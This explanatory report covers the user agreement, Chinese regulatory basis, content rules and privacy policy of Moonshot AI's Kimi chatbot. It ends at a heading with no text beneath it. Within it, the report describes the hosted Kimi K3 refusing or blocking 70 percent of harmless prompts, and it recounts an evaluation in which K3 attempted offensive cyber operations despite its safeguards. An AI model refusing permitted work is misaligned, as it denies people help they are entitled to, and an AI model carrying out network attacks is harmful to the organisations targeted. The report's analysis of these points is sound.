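# The User Agreement, Content Rules and Privacy Policy of Moonshot AI's Kimi Chatbot

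## The documents that bind Kimi users and the Chinese rules behind them

Kimi is an AI chatbot made by Moonshot AI, a Beijing company (legally Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd.). A user types a request or uploads a file, and a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, writes the answer. The company has built other products on the same models. The menu of its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* includes Kimi Work (a desktop agent for office tasks), Kimi Code (for programmers), WebBridge (a browser extension), Kimi Claw (AI agents that run around the clock) and a platform for developers to use the models directly.

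The newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in late October 2026 and placed fourth on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the top open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) once Moonshot AI released the files. Cheng (2026), in *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model*, reported that it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Cheng also cited a Bloomberg report that a private funding round had valued the company at about $50 billion and that it was aiming for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027.

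Moonshot AI's contracts bind people who use Kimi in mainland China. Much of the contracts' content comes from Chinese regulation of generative AI, some of it clause by clause.

### The agreements and which one prevails

The main contract is the User Agreement, whose English version is Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026). The current text took effect on 12 November 2026 and covers users in mainland China; the company directs everyone else to kimi.ai and separate terms. A user accepts the agreement by clicking "Agree" or by using the service. Continued use also counts as acceptance of any later change, and the only remedy the agreement offers users who object is to stop using Kimi. Users under 18 need a guardian's consent.

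Moonshot AI supplements the User Agreement with several "Specific Agreements", which include product rules as well as separate contracts, and gives them the same legal force. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), in effect since 4 August, covers the collection, use, storage and sharing of personal information. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Children's Privacy Policy* (2026) applies to users under 18. It is part of the Privacy Policy and uses the same definitions unless it sets its own. The Kimi Paid Services Agreement applies to paying users. The Kimi Account Cancellation Agreement sets the rules for closing an account, including the cooling-off period and what happens to the user's data and paid benefits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Extra Usage Rules* (2026) govern prepaid credit for subscribers who have used up their subscription allowance. The minimum top-up is 25 yuan and the maximum balance is 10,000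 yuan.

If a Specific Agreement conflicts with the User Agreement, the Specific Agreement prevails, so someone who reads only the User Agreement can misunderstand their position. Suppose a subscriber holds a few thousand yuan of extra credit and Moonshot AI shuts the service down for reasons of its own. Clause 10.3 of the User Agreement promises compensation for unexpired paid rights "in accordance with the principle of fairness". Under the Extra Usage Rules, top-ups are "generally non-refundable" and the company may end the credit scheme at any time. If these terms conflict, the Extra Usage Rules prevail and the subscriber loses. But the other agreements govern any matter the Extra Usage Rules do not address, and those rules do not address compensation when the company itself withdraws the credit. The subscriber could fairly argue that clause 10.3 still applies. The User Agreement has no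 rule for conflicts between Specific Agreements.

Clause 13.4 gives the Chinese and English texts equal legal effect, except that the Chinese prevails wherever they differ. Translation can matter even for basic terms. The English text bans "illegal" and "harmful" content. The Chinese phrase is probably 违法不良信息, a stock expression in Chinese internet regulation that other translators render as "illegal and unhealthy information". "Unhealthy" gives English readers a better idea of what is banned, because the second category includes gossip and vulgarity as well as material that most people would call harmful. Chinese law governs the contract, and if negotiation fails, either side may sue in the court with jurisdiction over the company's home address in Beijing.

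### The Interim Measures

The central regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published them with six other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. As background, an official question-and-answer sheet, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, states that generative AI had brought economic opportunities but also false information, violations of personal information rights, data security problems and bias.

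Article 2 applies the Interim Measures to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The Measures do not apply to companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. This scope probably explains why Moonshot AI's terms depend on the user's location and not on nationality or language.

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires both providers and users of a service to uphold "socialist core values" and not to generate material that the law prohibits, including incitement to subvert state power, pornography and false information. Providers must also take steps against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data and run the service. Article 9 requires a provider to sign a service agreement with its registered users that sets out both sides' rights and obligations, so the User Agreement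 is itself a legal requirement. The same article gives the provider the legal responsibility of a producer of online content, while clause 5.2 of Moonshot AI's User Agreement makes users responsible for their Input (what they submit) and Output (what the model generates). The contract can settle how the company and its users divide liability between themselves, but presumably it cannot relieve the company of its own duty to the regulator.

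Under Article 11, the provider must protect users' input and usage records, may not collect personal information it does not need, and may not unlawfully keep or share records that identify a user. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report to the authorities. If a user engages in illegal activity, the provider must take measures such as warning the user, restricting functions, or suspending or terminating service, and it must keep records and report the matter. The User Agreement lists its sanctions in much the same order.

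### The filing procedure

Article 17 also requires providers to file certain generative AI services, meaning to register them with the authorities after a security assessment. The rule covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which means they can influence what the public thinks or does. The phrase is broad and could easily cover a chatbot open to the general public. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in Guangzhou, distinguishes three procedures.

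The main one is the generative AI filing, which the guide calls the large model filing. The provider first assesses its own service. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024, usually cited as TC260-003), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out how to do this and requires providers to submit the resulting report when they file. The provincial office of the CAC passes the application to the national CAC, which, if the application succeeds, publishes a filing number in a regularly updated list on its website.

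The algorithm filing is older and runs through a separate online system. Within ten working days of launching its service, a provider must submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, the CAC then has 30 working days to issue and publish a number or refuse with reasons, and the provider must report later changes within ten working days. The procedure covers chatbots because of China's rules on "deep synthesis", the regulatory term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The law firm Han Kun (2023) noted that, unlike the general algorithm rules, these rules require companies that supply the underlying technology to file, as well as those that run the service.

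The third procedure is a simpler registration for services that call an already filed model through a programming interface. A small company that puts its own front end on someone else's model would use this procedure.

### What the assessment tests

TC260-003 was the first detailed account of what the security assessment should contain. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, described it as the yardstick for the assessment in Article 17. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, which make competing models, were among the organisations that drafted it, but Moonshot AI was not.

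Both documents divide the assessment into training data, the model, and the safety measures around the service, and both work from a list of 31 risks. Eight of these concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information. A provider then needs a list of keywords and several banks of test questions. GB/T 45654-2025 sets these figures:

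| Item | Minimum size | Test and required result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | Used for filtering and spot checks |
| Questions that test generated content | 2,000, updated monthly | At least 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software; at least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, updated monthly | At least 300 sampled; at least 95% refused |
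| Questions the model should answer | 500, updated monthly | At least 300 sampled; no more than 5% refused |

Each of the eight "core values" risks needs at least 200 keywords, and each of the nine forms of discrimination needs at least 100. The other risks have no minimum. These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, and the provider chooses how to fill the remaining 7,500. In the main question bank, each of those seventeen risks needs at least 50 questions, and every other risk needs at least 20.

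The bank of questions that a model should answer keeps a provider from passing by refusing every sensitive question. The bank has to cover China's political system, beliefs, national image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that declined every question about Chinese politics would fail. To pass, the model has to answer such questions without producing content that falls under any of the 31 risks.

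A provider may not collect training data from a source if more than 5 percent of the sampled material is illegal or unhealthy. After filtering, at least 96 percent of the items must pass a manual check and at least 98 percent must pass a software check.

TC260-003 had already set the national standard's main figures: minimums of 10,000 keywords and 2,000 questions, and a 90 percent pass rate.

GB/T 45654-2025 requires a provider to disclose, in the service agreement and other easily visible places, the service's limitations, a summary of its models and algorithms, and what personal information it collects and why. The provider must also make public which people and uses the service suits, and warn users in the agreement about intellectual property risks in generated content. The opening clauses of the User Agreement appear to follow these requirements, stating that Kimi is primarily for adults,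 for personal study, research, daily life and entertainment, and that its Output may be wrong. The agreement's list of banned content matches the Chinese rules more closely. TC260-003 defines illegal and unhealthy information by reference to an earlier CAC regulation with 11 illegal types and 9 unhealthy ones, and the User Agreement lists 11 items under illegal content and 9 under harmful content.

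How binding these standards are is debatable. Jia Kai, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wrote in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that TC260-003 has no mandatory force and that its effect depends on how regulators, companies and outside assessors use it. That is formally correct, and the "T" in GB/T likewise marks a recommended standard. The 95 and 5 percent refusal rates appear only in an appendix "for reference", while the 90 percent pass rate is in the main text. In practice, however, a company that needs a filing number must submit an assessment, and ignoring the only detailed official method would be risky. The stricter parts may have less force. The Georgetown University centre that translated the 2025 standard thought it unclear how enforceable they are when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so fast.

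### Kimi's own filings

Moonshot AI's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026), last updated on 20 July, lists two filings. The generative AI filing is for "Moonshot (Kimi Large Model)", number Beijing-MoonShot-20231016, dated 3 November 2023. The deep synthesis filing is for "Moonshot Language Model Algorithm-2", number 110108896786101240023, dated June 2024. Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd. made both filings. The notice covers the kimi.com website, the Kimi app and its PC version, the Kimi Claw app, the mini-programs, and any new forms the company may add.

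These entries are good evidence that an identifiable company went through the procedure and that the regulator accepted its application, but much weaker evidence of how Kimi behaves now. The generative AI filing is nearly three years older than K3.1 Pro. It also predates TC260-003, published in February 2024 (a draft had circulated since October 2023), and is two years older than the national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, so the figures in the table may not have applied to it. The national standard requires a provider to have a mechanism for repeating its in-house assessment after an important model update, and assessors are to check for the records. Moonshot AI's notice does not list K3 or K3.1 Pro by name, so it does not show whether the regulator has examined the model that answers users today.

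Even a model that recently passed at 90 percent could have produced one of the listed risks in as many as 100 of 1,000 sampled answers. The test also applies to the model's raw output, whereas users see what is left after filtering. The pass rate could therefore make the finished service look worse than it is, if the filters catch most of the model's bad answers, or better, if they also block many harmless ones.

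Outsiders cannot check the result either. Moonshot AI's notice gives names, numbers, dates and links to the official lists, but no test scores or assessment report. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, an article on the algorithm filing in the social science journal of the Nanjing Institute of Technology, Liu (2025) criticised the lack of a proper disclosure mechanism and the unclear limits on what companies have to file. Liu also found that lawyers disagree about what kind of legal act a filing is, and argued for treating it as an "administrative fact", which would make it more like an official record than a permit.

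## What users may not do and how the rules are enforced

Moonshot AI puts most of its prohibitions in section 4 of the User Agreement. Clauses 4.4 and 4.5 copy a Chinese regulation on online publishing almost item by item, which explains much of what seems odd about them as rules for a chatbot.

### Accounts, Input and purposes

Users register with a mobile number or with a third-party account that has passed a real-name check. Clause 4.1 makes them responsible for giving true registration details and for all activity on their accounts. It bans impersonation, bulk registration, unofficial payment channels and lending accounts. Usernames, avatars and profiles may not contain illegal or harmful information.

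Clause 4.2 bars users from submitting Input that contains state secrets, data affecting national security, or anything that infringes other people's rights, including copyright, reputation and privacy. To submit another person's details, users must get that person's informed consent (separate consent if the information is sensitive) or first anonymise the details to the legal standard. Users may submit trade secrets only if they have the right to process them and mask them first. Read literally, the clause would require someone who pastes in a group chat for a summary to get consent from everyone whose details appear in it, unless the chat is anonymised, and few people will think to ask.

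Clause 4.3 bans improper purposes such as fraud, unfair competition, infringing intellectual property and illegally collecting personal information. It also bans violations of "technology ethics" and "business ethics" without defining either term. The November version added an item on atrocities such as genocide.

### Illegal and harmful content

Clauses 4.4 and 4.5 come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), in force since 1 March 2020 and called the 2020 Provisions below. Clause 4.4 follows Article 6 and clause 4.5 follows Article 7, both keeping the original order throughout.

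| Clause | Article | Subject | Difference between the English texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4(a) | 6(1) | Opposing the basic principles of the Constitution | None |
| 4.4(b) | 6(2) | National security, state secrets, subversion, national unity | None |
| 4.4(c) | 6(3) | National honour and interests | None |
| 4.4(d) | 6(4) | Heroes and martyrs | None |
| 4.4(e) | 6(5) | Terrorism and extremism | The article also names incitement to terrorist or extremist acts |
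| 4.4(f) | 6(6) | Ethnic hatred and discrimination | The clause makes harm to ethnic unity a separate ground |
| 4.4(g) | 6(7) | Religious policy and cults | The article adds "feudal superstitions" |
| 4.4(h) | 6(8) | Rumours and disorder | The article has "and", the clause "or" |
| 4.4(i) | 6(9) | Obscenity, gambling, violence, incitement to crime | The article refers to disseminating these |
| 4.4(j) | 6(10) | Insult, defamation, other people's rights | The article names reputation and privacy |
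| 4.4(k) | 6(11) | Anything else the law prohibits | None of substance |
| 4.5(a) | 7(1) | Exaggerated titles that do not match the content | None |
| 4.5(b) | 7(2) | Gossip and scandal | The article refers to "speculating in" these |
| 4.5(c) | 7(3) | Improper comments on disasters and accidents | None |
| 4.5(d) | 7(4) | Sexual innuendo | None |
| 4.5(e) | 7(5) | Blood, horror and cruelty | The clause makes causing discomfort a separate ground |
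| 4.5(f) | 7(6) | Discrimination against groups or regions | None |
| 4.5(g) | 7(7) | Vulgarity and kitsch | None of substance |
| 4.5(h) | 7(8) | Content that may lead minors into unsafe or bad habits | None |
| 4.5(i) | 7(9) | Anything else bad for the online environment | None |

Some of the small differences may be translators' choices, but the opening words of the two lists matter more. Article 6 forbids producers of online content from making, copying or releasing illegal information. Article 7 only requires them to take measures to "prevent and resist" the second category. Moonshot AI dropped this distinction and worded clause 4.5 as an outright "must not". A user who asks for exaggerated headlines for a parody newspaper therefore breaks the contract, although the regulation would only require a publisher to take measures against such headlines.

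The 2020 Provisions are mainly about publishing. Article 41 defines a producer as someone who "produces, reproduces and releases" content, and Article 18 forbids ordinary users to release illegal information when they post, reply or send messages. A private draft is at most a marginal case under those rules. But Clause 4.4 bans using Kimi to "create, copy or publish" illegal content. Because a chatbot creates text every time it answers, the word "create" extends a list made for publishers to private drafts. The company had little choice about illegal content, because the Interim Measures already forbid users to generate it. The contract seems to be the main basis for extending the ban to gossip and kitsch.

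### Hacking, competing models and circumvention

Clause 4.6 first bans breaking into networks, probing them for weaknesses without permission, spreading malicious programs, and knowingly helping others do these things. The model's safeguards may not prevent such use. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

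The rest of the clause mostly protects the business. Users may not reverse engineer the service, run scripts that imitate manual use, flood it with repeated requests or resell it. They also need authorisation to use Kimi to develop products or models that "may compete" with it. A start-up that used Kimi to write code for its own chatbot would seem to need permission. The *Kimi Code Community Guidelines*, which cover Moonshot AI's programming product, have a narrower rule against training other models on its outputs. The ban on reverse engineering also covers the models, which is strange for K3 because anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

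Clause 4.7 bans attempts to "input or generate illegal speech" through evasions including homophones, variants and garbled text. Chinese internet users often replace a sensitive word with another that sounds the same. Because the ban covers input, a user's message can be a breach even if Kimi refuses to answer. The clause also bans malicious jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) and removing the labels on AI-generated material. It makes no exception for security research.

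### Labels on Kimi's Output

Section 6 of the User Agreement implements China's rules for labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) gives an English translation. The rules distinguish explicit identifiers, which people can see or hear, from implicit identifiers in a file's metadata. Implicit identifiers record that the content is synthetic, who provided it and a reference number. A platform where someone later posts the file must check the metadata and add a visible notice if it finds the identifier. If the metadata has no identifier but the platform detects other traces of AI generation, it must label the post as suspected AI content.

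Kimi adds both explicit and implicit identifiers to Output by default. A user can ask for Output without the explicit identifier, or use a function that Moonshot AI provides for this, but the implicit identifier stays. Article 9 of the labelling rules allows such requests if the agreement sets out the user's responsibilities and the provider keeps logs for at least six months. Clause 6 does not mention the logs.

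The contract is again stricter than its source, because Article 10 of the labelling rules forbids people to remove identifiers "maliciously", while clause 6.3 forbids removing, hiding or altering them at all. If the only visible label is a notice on Kimi's screen, a student who copies a paragraph into an essay will not copy the label, and clause 6.3 does not make clear whether that counts as removal. The labelling rules do require anyone who posts AI-generated material on an online platform to declare it.

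### Human-like services

Section 7 covers anthropomorphic interactive services, such as companions and characters. It is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which the CAC and four other bodies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures apply to services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover question answering or work assistance without such interaction. Most use of Kimi is therefore probably exempt, but a character that a user talks to every evening for comfort would be covered.

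Providers of these services may not foster emotional dependence or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Banned content includes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. Providers must also give a two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins presents this as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, the reminder is in a separate sentence and applies to every two hours of continuous use by any user.

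Clause 7.2 treats these duties as optional for the company, which "may" adopt time reminders, warnings about over-reliance, feature restrictions and spending limits. The clause leaves product pages and prompts to specify when each measure applies. Users must accept the measures and not interfere with them. The contract alone does not entitle a user to a reminder after two hours, even where the regulation requires one.

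### Sanctions, liability and appeals

Under clauses 3.2 and 8.1, Moonshot AI may act without notice against a user who breaks the law, the agreement or its platform rules. It can issue a warning, delete content, restrict features, freeze or close the account and bar the user from registering again. It can also cancel paid rights without compensation, so a subscriber could lose the rest of a year's subscription. The company makes "independent judgments" about breaches from the user's information and behaviour, may announce the result publicly, and decides whether to restore the account. Its rules for Kimi Code give some idea of the evidence, since risk detection there uses IP addresses, conversation behaviour and usage figures. For that product, the company also promises to review a case before acting and to act according to its severity, but the User Agreement contains no such promise.

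The agreement places heavier liability on users than on the company. Clause 8.2 requires users to compensate the company in full for losses their breaches cause, including legal fees, settlements and administrative fines. Clause 9.6 limits the company's own direct liability to the fees the user has paid, which is zero for a free user. The administrative fines could be large for an individual, since the rules on human-like services allow up to 200,000 yuan where a violation harms someone's life or health. A user could argue that a regulator fines a company for its own failings and that the user's breach did not cause the whole loss, but clause 8.2 does not address this.

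Users appeal by email. Clause 14.2 sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the company to give reasons or pass the case to a second reviewer. Moonshot AI's *Account suspension & appeals*, a help page on the international site, adds only that the company will investigate and respond as soon as possible. Article 21 of the human-like services rules requires a clear procedure and a time limit for replies, so an email address alone would not be enough for companion services. A user whose appeal is rejected or ignored can still sue in Beijing.

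### An example: satire about a revolutionary hero

Clause 4.4(d) bans content that distorts or disparages the deeds of heroes and martyrs, with no exception for satire, fiction or private use. A subscriber who asks Kimi for a comic monologue mocking a celebrated civil war soldier for sleeping through his famous battle therefore risks breaking this rule. A factual question about the same soldier doesn't carry that risk, since under the national standard a model should answer it.

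If Kimi refuses to write the monologue, it has created nothing, so a breach of clause 4.4 is hard to establish. Trying again with a homophone for the soldier's name is riskier for the subscriber, because clause 4.7 covers the attempt. If Kimi does write the monologue, clause 5.2 makes the subscriber responsible for it, even though the model generated every word. Moonshot AI can then decide that there was a breach and respond with anything from a warning to closing the account and cancelling the subscription. It must also report the matter under the Interim Measures.

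Posting the monologue clearly makes the subscriber a producer under the 2020 Provisions, and the platform that hosts the post must remove it and take action against the account there. Article 40 also allows for criminal liability if the act amounts to a crime. If the regulator fines Moonshot AI as well, clause 8.2 lets the company claim the money from the subscriber. The subscriber would still contest the closure of their Kimi account by email.

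### Vague categories and legal duties

Critics of the 2020 Provisions object that such vague terms allow arbitrary punishment. Yamamoto (2021) introduced a Japanese translation of the Provisions by quoting a Kyodo news agency report that a wide range of content could become punishable, depending on how the Party and government interpret the rules. The User Agreement has the same problem because it does not define kitsch or an "improper" comment on a disaster, and the company both interprets these terms and imposes the penalties.

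The law gives the company little discretion, and copying the official list word for word makes it hard to accuse the company of leaving something out. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires platforms to write rules, improve their user agreements, deal with both categories of content when they find it, and report it to the authorities. The regulation defines platforms by their transmission of content, so a chatbot may not qualify, but the Interim Measures impose similar duties on it.

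Legal duty explains the lists of prohibited content much better than it explains the enforcement procedure. Article 34 requires action against people who produce illegal content, and its list of measures begins with a warning and a request for correction. Moonshot AI chose to allow sanctions without notice and the loss of paid rights without compensation, neither of which the article requires. It also chose to cover harmful content, which the article does not mention.

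### How Kimi models handle political questions

Published tests give some idea of how the content rules work in practice, though all of them predate K3.1 Pro. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese figure was similar to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These figures measure agreement, not how often Kimi refused to answer.

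CAISI's assignment is political. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 25* reported that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a Commerce Department programme to test Chinese models for this. That is a reason to be cautious about the choice of questions, but it would not easily explain such a large gap between languages. Most people bound by the User Agreement presumably write to Kimi in Chinese, so the highest figure is the relevant one for them.

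The best evidence on K3 is in English. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 current models to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial political facts; 50 factually grounded criticisms of China, such as its violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen protests; and claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media campaigns. Each claim came in four differently worded prompts, and another AI model judged the replies. K3 wrote the post without toning down the claim in 88 percent of cases for the uncontroversial facts, 24 percent for the criticisms of China and 25 percent for the state media claims.

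Moonshot AI's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer. The filter cannot fully explain the result, because even if K3 had complied with all 55, its rate would have risen only to about 52 percent, still far below 88 percent. The model itself probably also declined some prompts. Chinese regulation does not automatically lead to this result either, since GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, complied with 92 percent of the same prompts. Quelle and colleagues accessed the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary for developers, and the Kimi app may have different filters.

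Running the downloaded weights on other hardware avoids Moonshot AI's filter. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the downloaded model with the hosted version on prompts unrelated to politics. The downloaded model refused 4 percent of harmless prompts, while the hosted version refused or blocked 70 percent. The size of the gap is uncertain because the model's reasoning mode was on for one version and off for the other, and the audit's list of runs gives different figures for the same test. The filter clearly covers more than politics, since it also blocked 93 percent of a set of biology questions.

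None of these studies compared how the Kimi app and the K3 weights answer the same political questions. Research on DeepSeek suggests that downloading a model does not remove what it learned in training. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes a study that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 even when it was run locally. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* likewise found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official "information guidance". But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported a contrary result from the American company CTGT, which trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. When CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, it found that the new model had not inherited the censorship. CTGT tested only that pair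 of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over.

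## What happens to conversations and personal data

The Privacy Policy sets out what Moonshot AI may do with the files users upload to Kimi. A job seeker in Shanghai who asks the app to improve a résumé, for example, might upload a file containing their name, phone number, email address and ten years of employers.

### What the company collects

Moonshot AI has the job seeker's mobile number from registration, and it also collects the file, the request and Kimi's answer. If the user pastes text into the chat box, the company collects clipboard information too. In its browser extension, selecting text also counts as input. The app gathers technical data in the background, such as the device model, unique device identifiers, the IP address, the mobile carrier and the time of access.

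The policy is inconsistent about system logs. Section 2.4 describes log data as "non-communication content data", which suggests that the logs leave out what people write. But section 2.3 puts "conversation content" in the same category as device and log information. If section 2.3 is accurate, parts of the résumé could end up in the logs, and deleting the chat might not remove them from there.

The company promises to get separate consent before it processes sensitive personal information, such as a voiceprint or a precise location. This works for features with their own permission request, but less well for a résumé that mentions a health condition, because the company can hardly ask about the condition before Kimi has read the file. In its policy, the company mostly advises users to be careful with uploads.

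### Training and the opt-out

Clause 5.3 of the User Agreement gives Moonshot AI a free licence to use Input, Output and feedback for "model optimization" within the limits of the law. The clause does not mention de-identification, but under the Privacy Policy the company will train on conversations only after encrypting and strictly de-identifying them, so that nobody can use them to re-identify a specific person. As a Specific Agreement, the Privacy Policy prevails over the User Agreement, so this condition should limit the licence.

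Moonshot AI rules out re-identification altogether, which is a stronger promise than the word "de-identified" suggests and close to a promise of anonymisation. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, de-identified data cannot identify a person without additional information, but it still counts as personal information. Anonymised data cannot identify anyone, the process cannot be reversed, and the law does not treat the result as personal information.

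A résumé is hard to anonymize. Software can easily remove the name and phone number, but the sequence of employers, dates and job titles may still point to one person, and removing those too would leave little worth training on. The policy does not describe Moonshot's method, so outsiders cannot judge how well it works.

Moonshot AI's help page *Data Usage and Sharing* explains that users can opt out of having their conversations used for training by emailing customer support and proving their identity. The company then has up to 30 calendar days to register the opt-out, and it does not promise to stop using the data while the request is pending. The opt-out applies to the whole account, so the job seeker cannot exclude just the résumé. Once it is registered, the company keeps both past and new conversations out of its training dataset, but a model already trained on the résumé would keep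 whatever it had learned. For customers of Kimi Business, the enterprise plan, the company promises to keep data out of training from the start, without a request.

TC260-003, the 2024 document on security assessments, calls for a convenient way to turn off training on user input. Its example is a setting that users can reach within four clicks of the main screen. The four clicks are only an example, so an email procedure does not automatically fail. Still, few people would call an identity check and a wait of up to 30 days convenient. Moonshot AI offers easier controls for most other data:

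| Data or use | How a user can stop or remove it |
|---|---|
| Precise location | Turn off the permission |
| Voiceprint | Delete it in the product |
| Saved memories | Turn the feature off in settings, or manage the saved items |
| Chat history | Delete the chat |
| Whole account | Delete it in settings, permanently |
| Training on conversations | Email customer support and pass an identity check |

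Saved memories are details that Kimi keeps or summarises from conversations to use in later replies. After reading the résumé, Kimi might save the fact that the user is an accountant looking for work. The policy has no rule on whether deleting a chat also deletes the memories drawn from it, so a cautious user would check both.

### Contractors, partners and advertisers

Section 4.1 lets Moonshot AI hire other companies for technical support, data analysis and similar services. These contractors may see only the personal information they need and must follow the company's instructions. Section 4.2 covers partners, including affiliates, whose programming interfaces or software development kits (ready-made code for building into an app) make Kimi's functions work. Read literally, the English text lets the company share data with partners only when the law requires consent and the user has not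 given it. This is probably a translation error, and the Chinese text prevails.

The help page is clearer. Moonshot AI promises there not to share or sell personal conversations without consent, a legal requirement or "the necessity to provide product features". The last exception is broad, and the company could try to use it to justify sharing conversations with anything from an analytics tool to an outside AI model.

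The company promises to give advertising partners only anonymised information, without conversations or files. These partners help show advertisements for Kimi on other websites and apps and measure the results. Measuring whether someone who saw an advertisement later installed Kimi often requires a device identifier, so the information may not be fully anonymous.

### Storage, deletion and the authorities

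In Section 5.1, Moonshot AI promises to store personal information in mainland China and not to provide it to anyone abroad without the user's separate consent and compliance with Chinese law. The policy sets no fixed retention period. The company keeps data for as long as its services need it, unless the law requires otherwise.

The job seeker can delete the chat or the whole account, but some data will remain. Under clause 2.3 of the User Agreement, Moonshot AI keeps registration data, behaviour records and other logs after an account closes, as laws such as the Cybersecurity Law require. The Privacy Policy also lets the company store data that is technically difficult to delete or anonymise, provided the company uses it only for security. The company keeps backups in separate locations, and the policy sets no deadline for removing deleted chats from them.

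Section 2.5 lists cases in which the company may process personal information without consent. One is to perform legal duties, including those related to national security and criminal investigations, and to follow "instructions from government authorities". In the policy, the company does not promise to tell the user about a government request, to insist on a court order or to publish the number of requests. Some disclosures may happen without a request, because the Interim Measures require the company to report illegal activity by users.

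### Children's data

The children's policy prevails over the Privacy Policy where they differ. Moonshot AI may collect the consenting adult's phone number or email address to verify that they are the minor's guardian. It promises to store minors' data in mainland China, encrypt it, limit and record staff access, and carry out a security assessment before giving it to a third party. It also promises not to share the data of identified minors on its own initiative unless the law provides for it or the guardian agrees.

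These protections depend on the company knowing that a user is a minor, and it admits that it cannot reliably tell. The guardian or the minor has to turn on Minors Mode, which restricts some functions and filters answers more strictly.

The company collects the same kinds of data from minors as from adults. The children's policy has no separate rule on training, so a 15-year-old's conversations presumably go into the training data, after de-identification, unless someone emails to opt out. The rules for policy changes are partly different from those for adults. The company promises to ask the guardian for consent again for a material change, but under the same section, letting a child keep using Kimi also counts as agreement to the updated policy.

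Under clause 11.3 of the User Agreement, anyone who uploads content containing a minor's information automatically agrees that Moonshot AI may process it. A teacher who uploads 30 pupils' essays for marking would be agreeing on behalf of their families, and it is doubtful that a teacher has the power to do so.

### An official notice and an analytics test

In May 2025, China's national cybersecurity notification centre listed Kimi among 35 apps that it said had broken the rules on personal information. It said Kimi had collected information in a way not directly connected with its functions. Such collection would contradict the principle of minimum necessity, which the current Privacy Policy promises to follow. The finding is weak evidence about Kimi today, because it concerned an app version more than a year older than this policy. It also concerned collection, and does not show that anyone's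 conversations leaked.

RuntimeWire reported in September 2026 that it had captured a Kimi prompt on its way to an analytics service belonging to ByteDance, which makes the rival chatbot Doubao. The current policy was already in effect. Section 4.1 allows data to be sent to analytics contractors, but it is unclear why this one would need the text of a prompt. If it did not, the transfer would breach the rule that contractors see only necessary information. RuntimeWire tested only one version of the app, and a capture of outgoing traffic cannot show what ByteDance did with the text.

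### Another person's résumé

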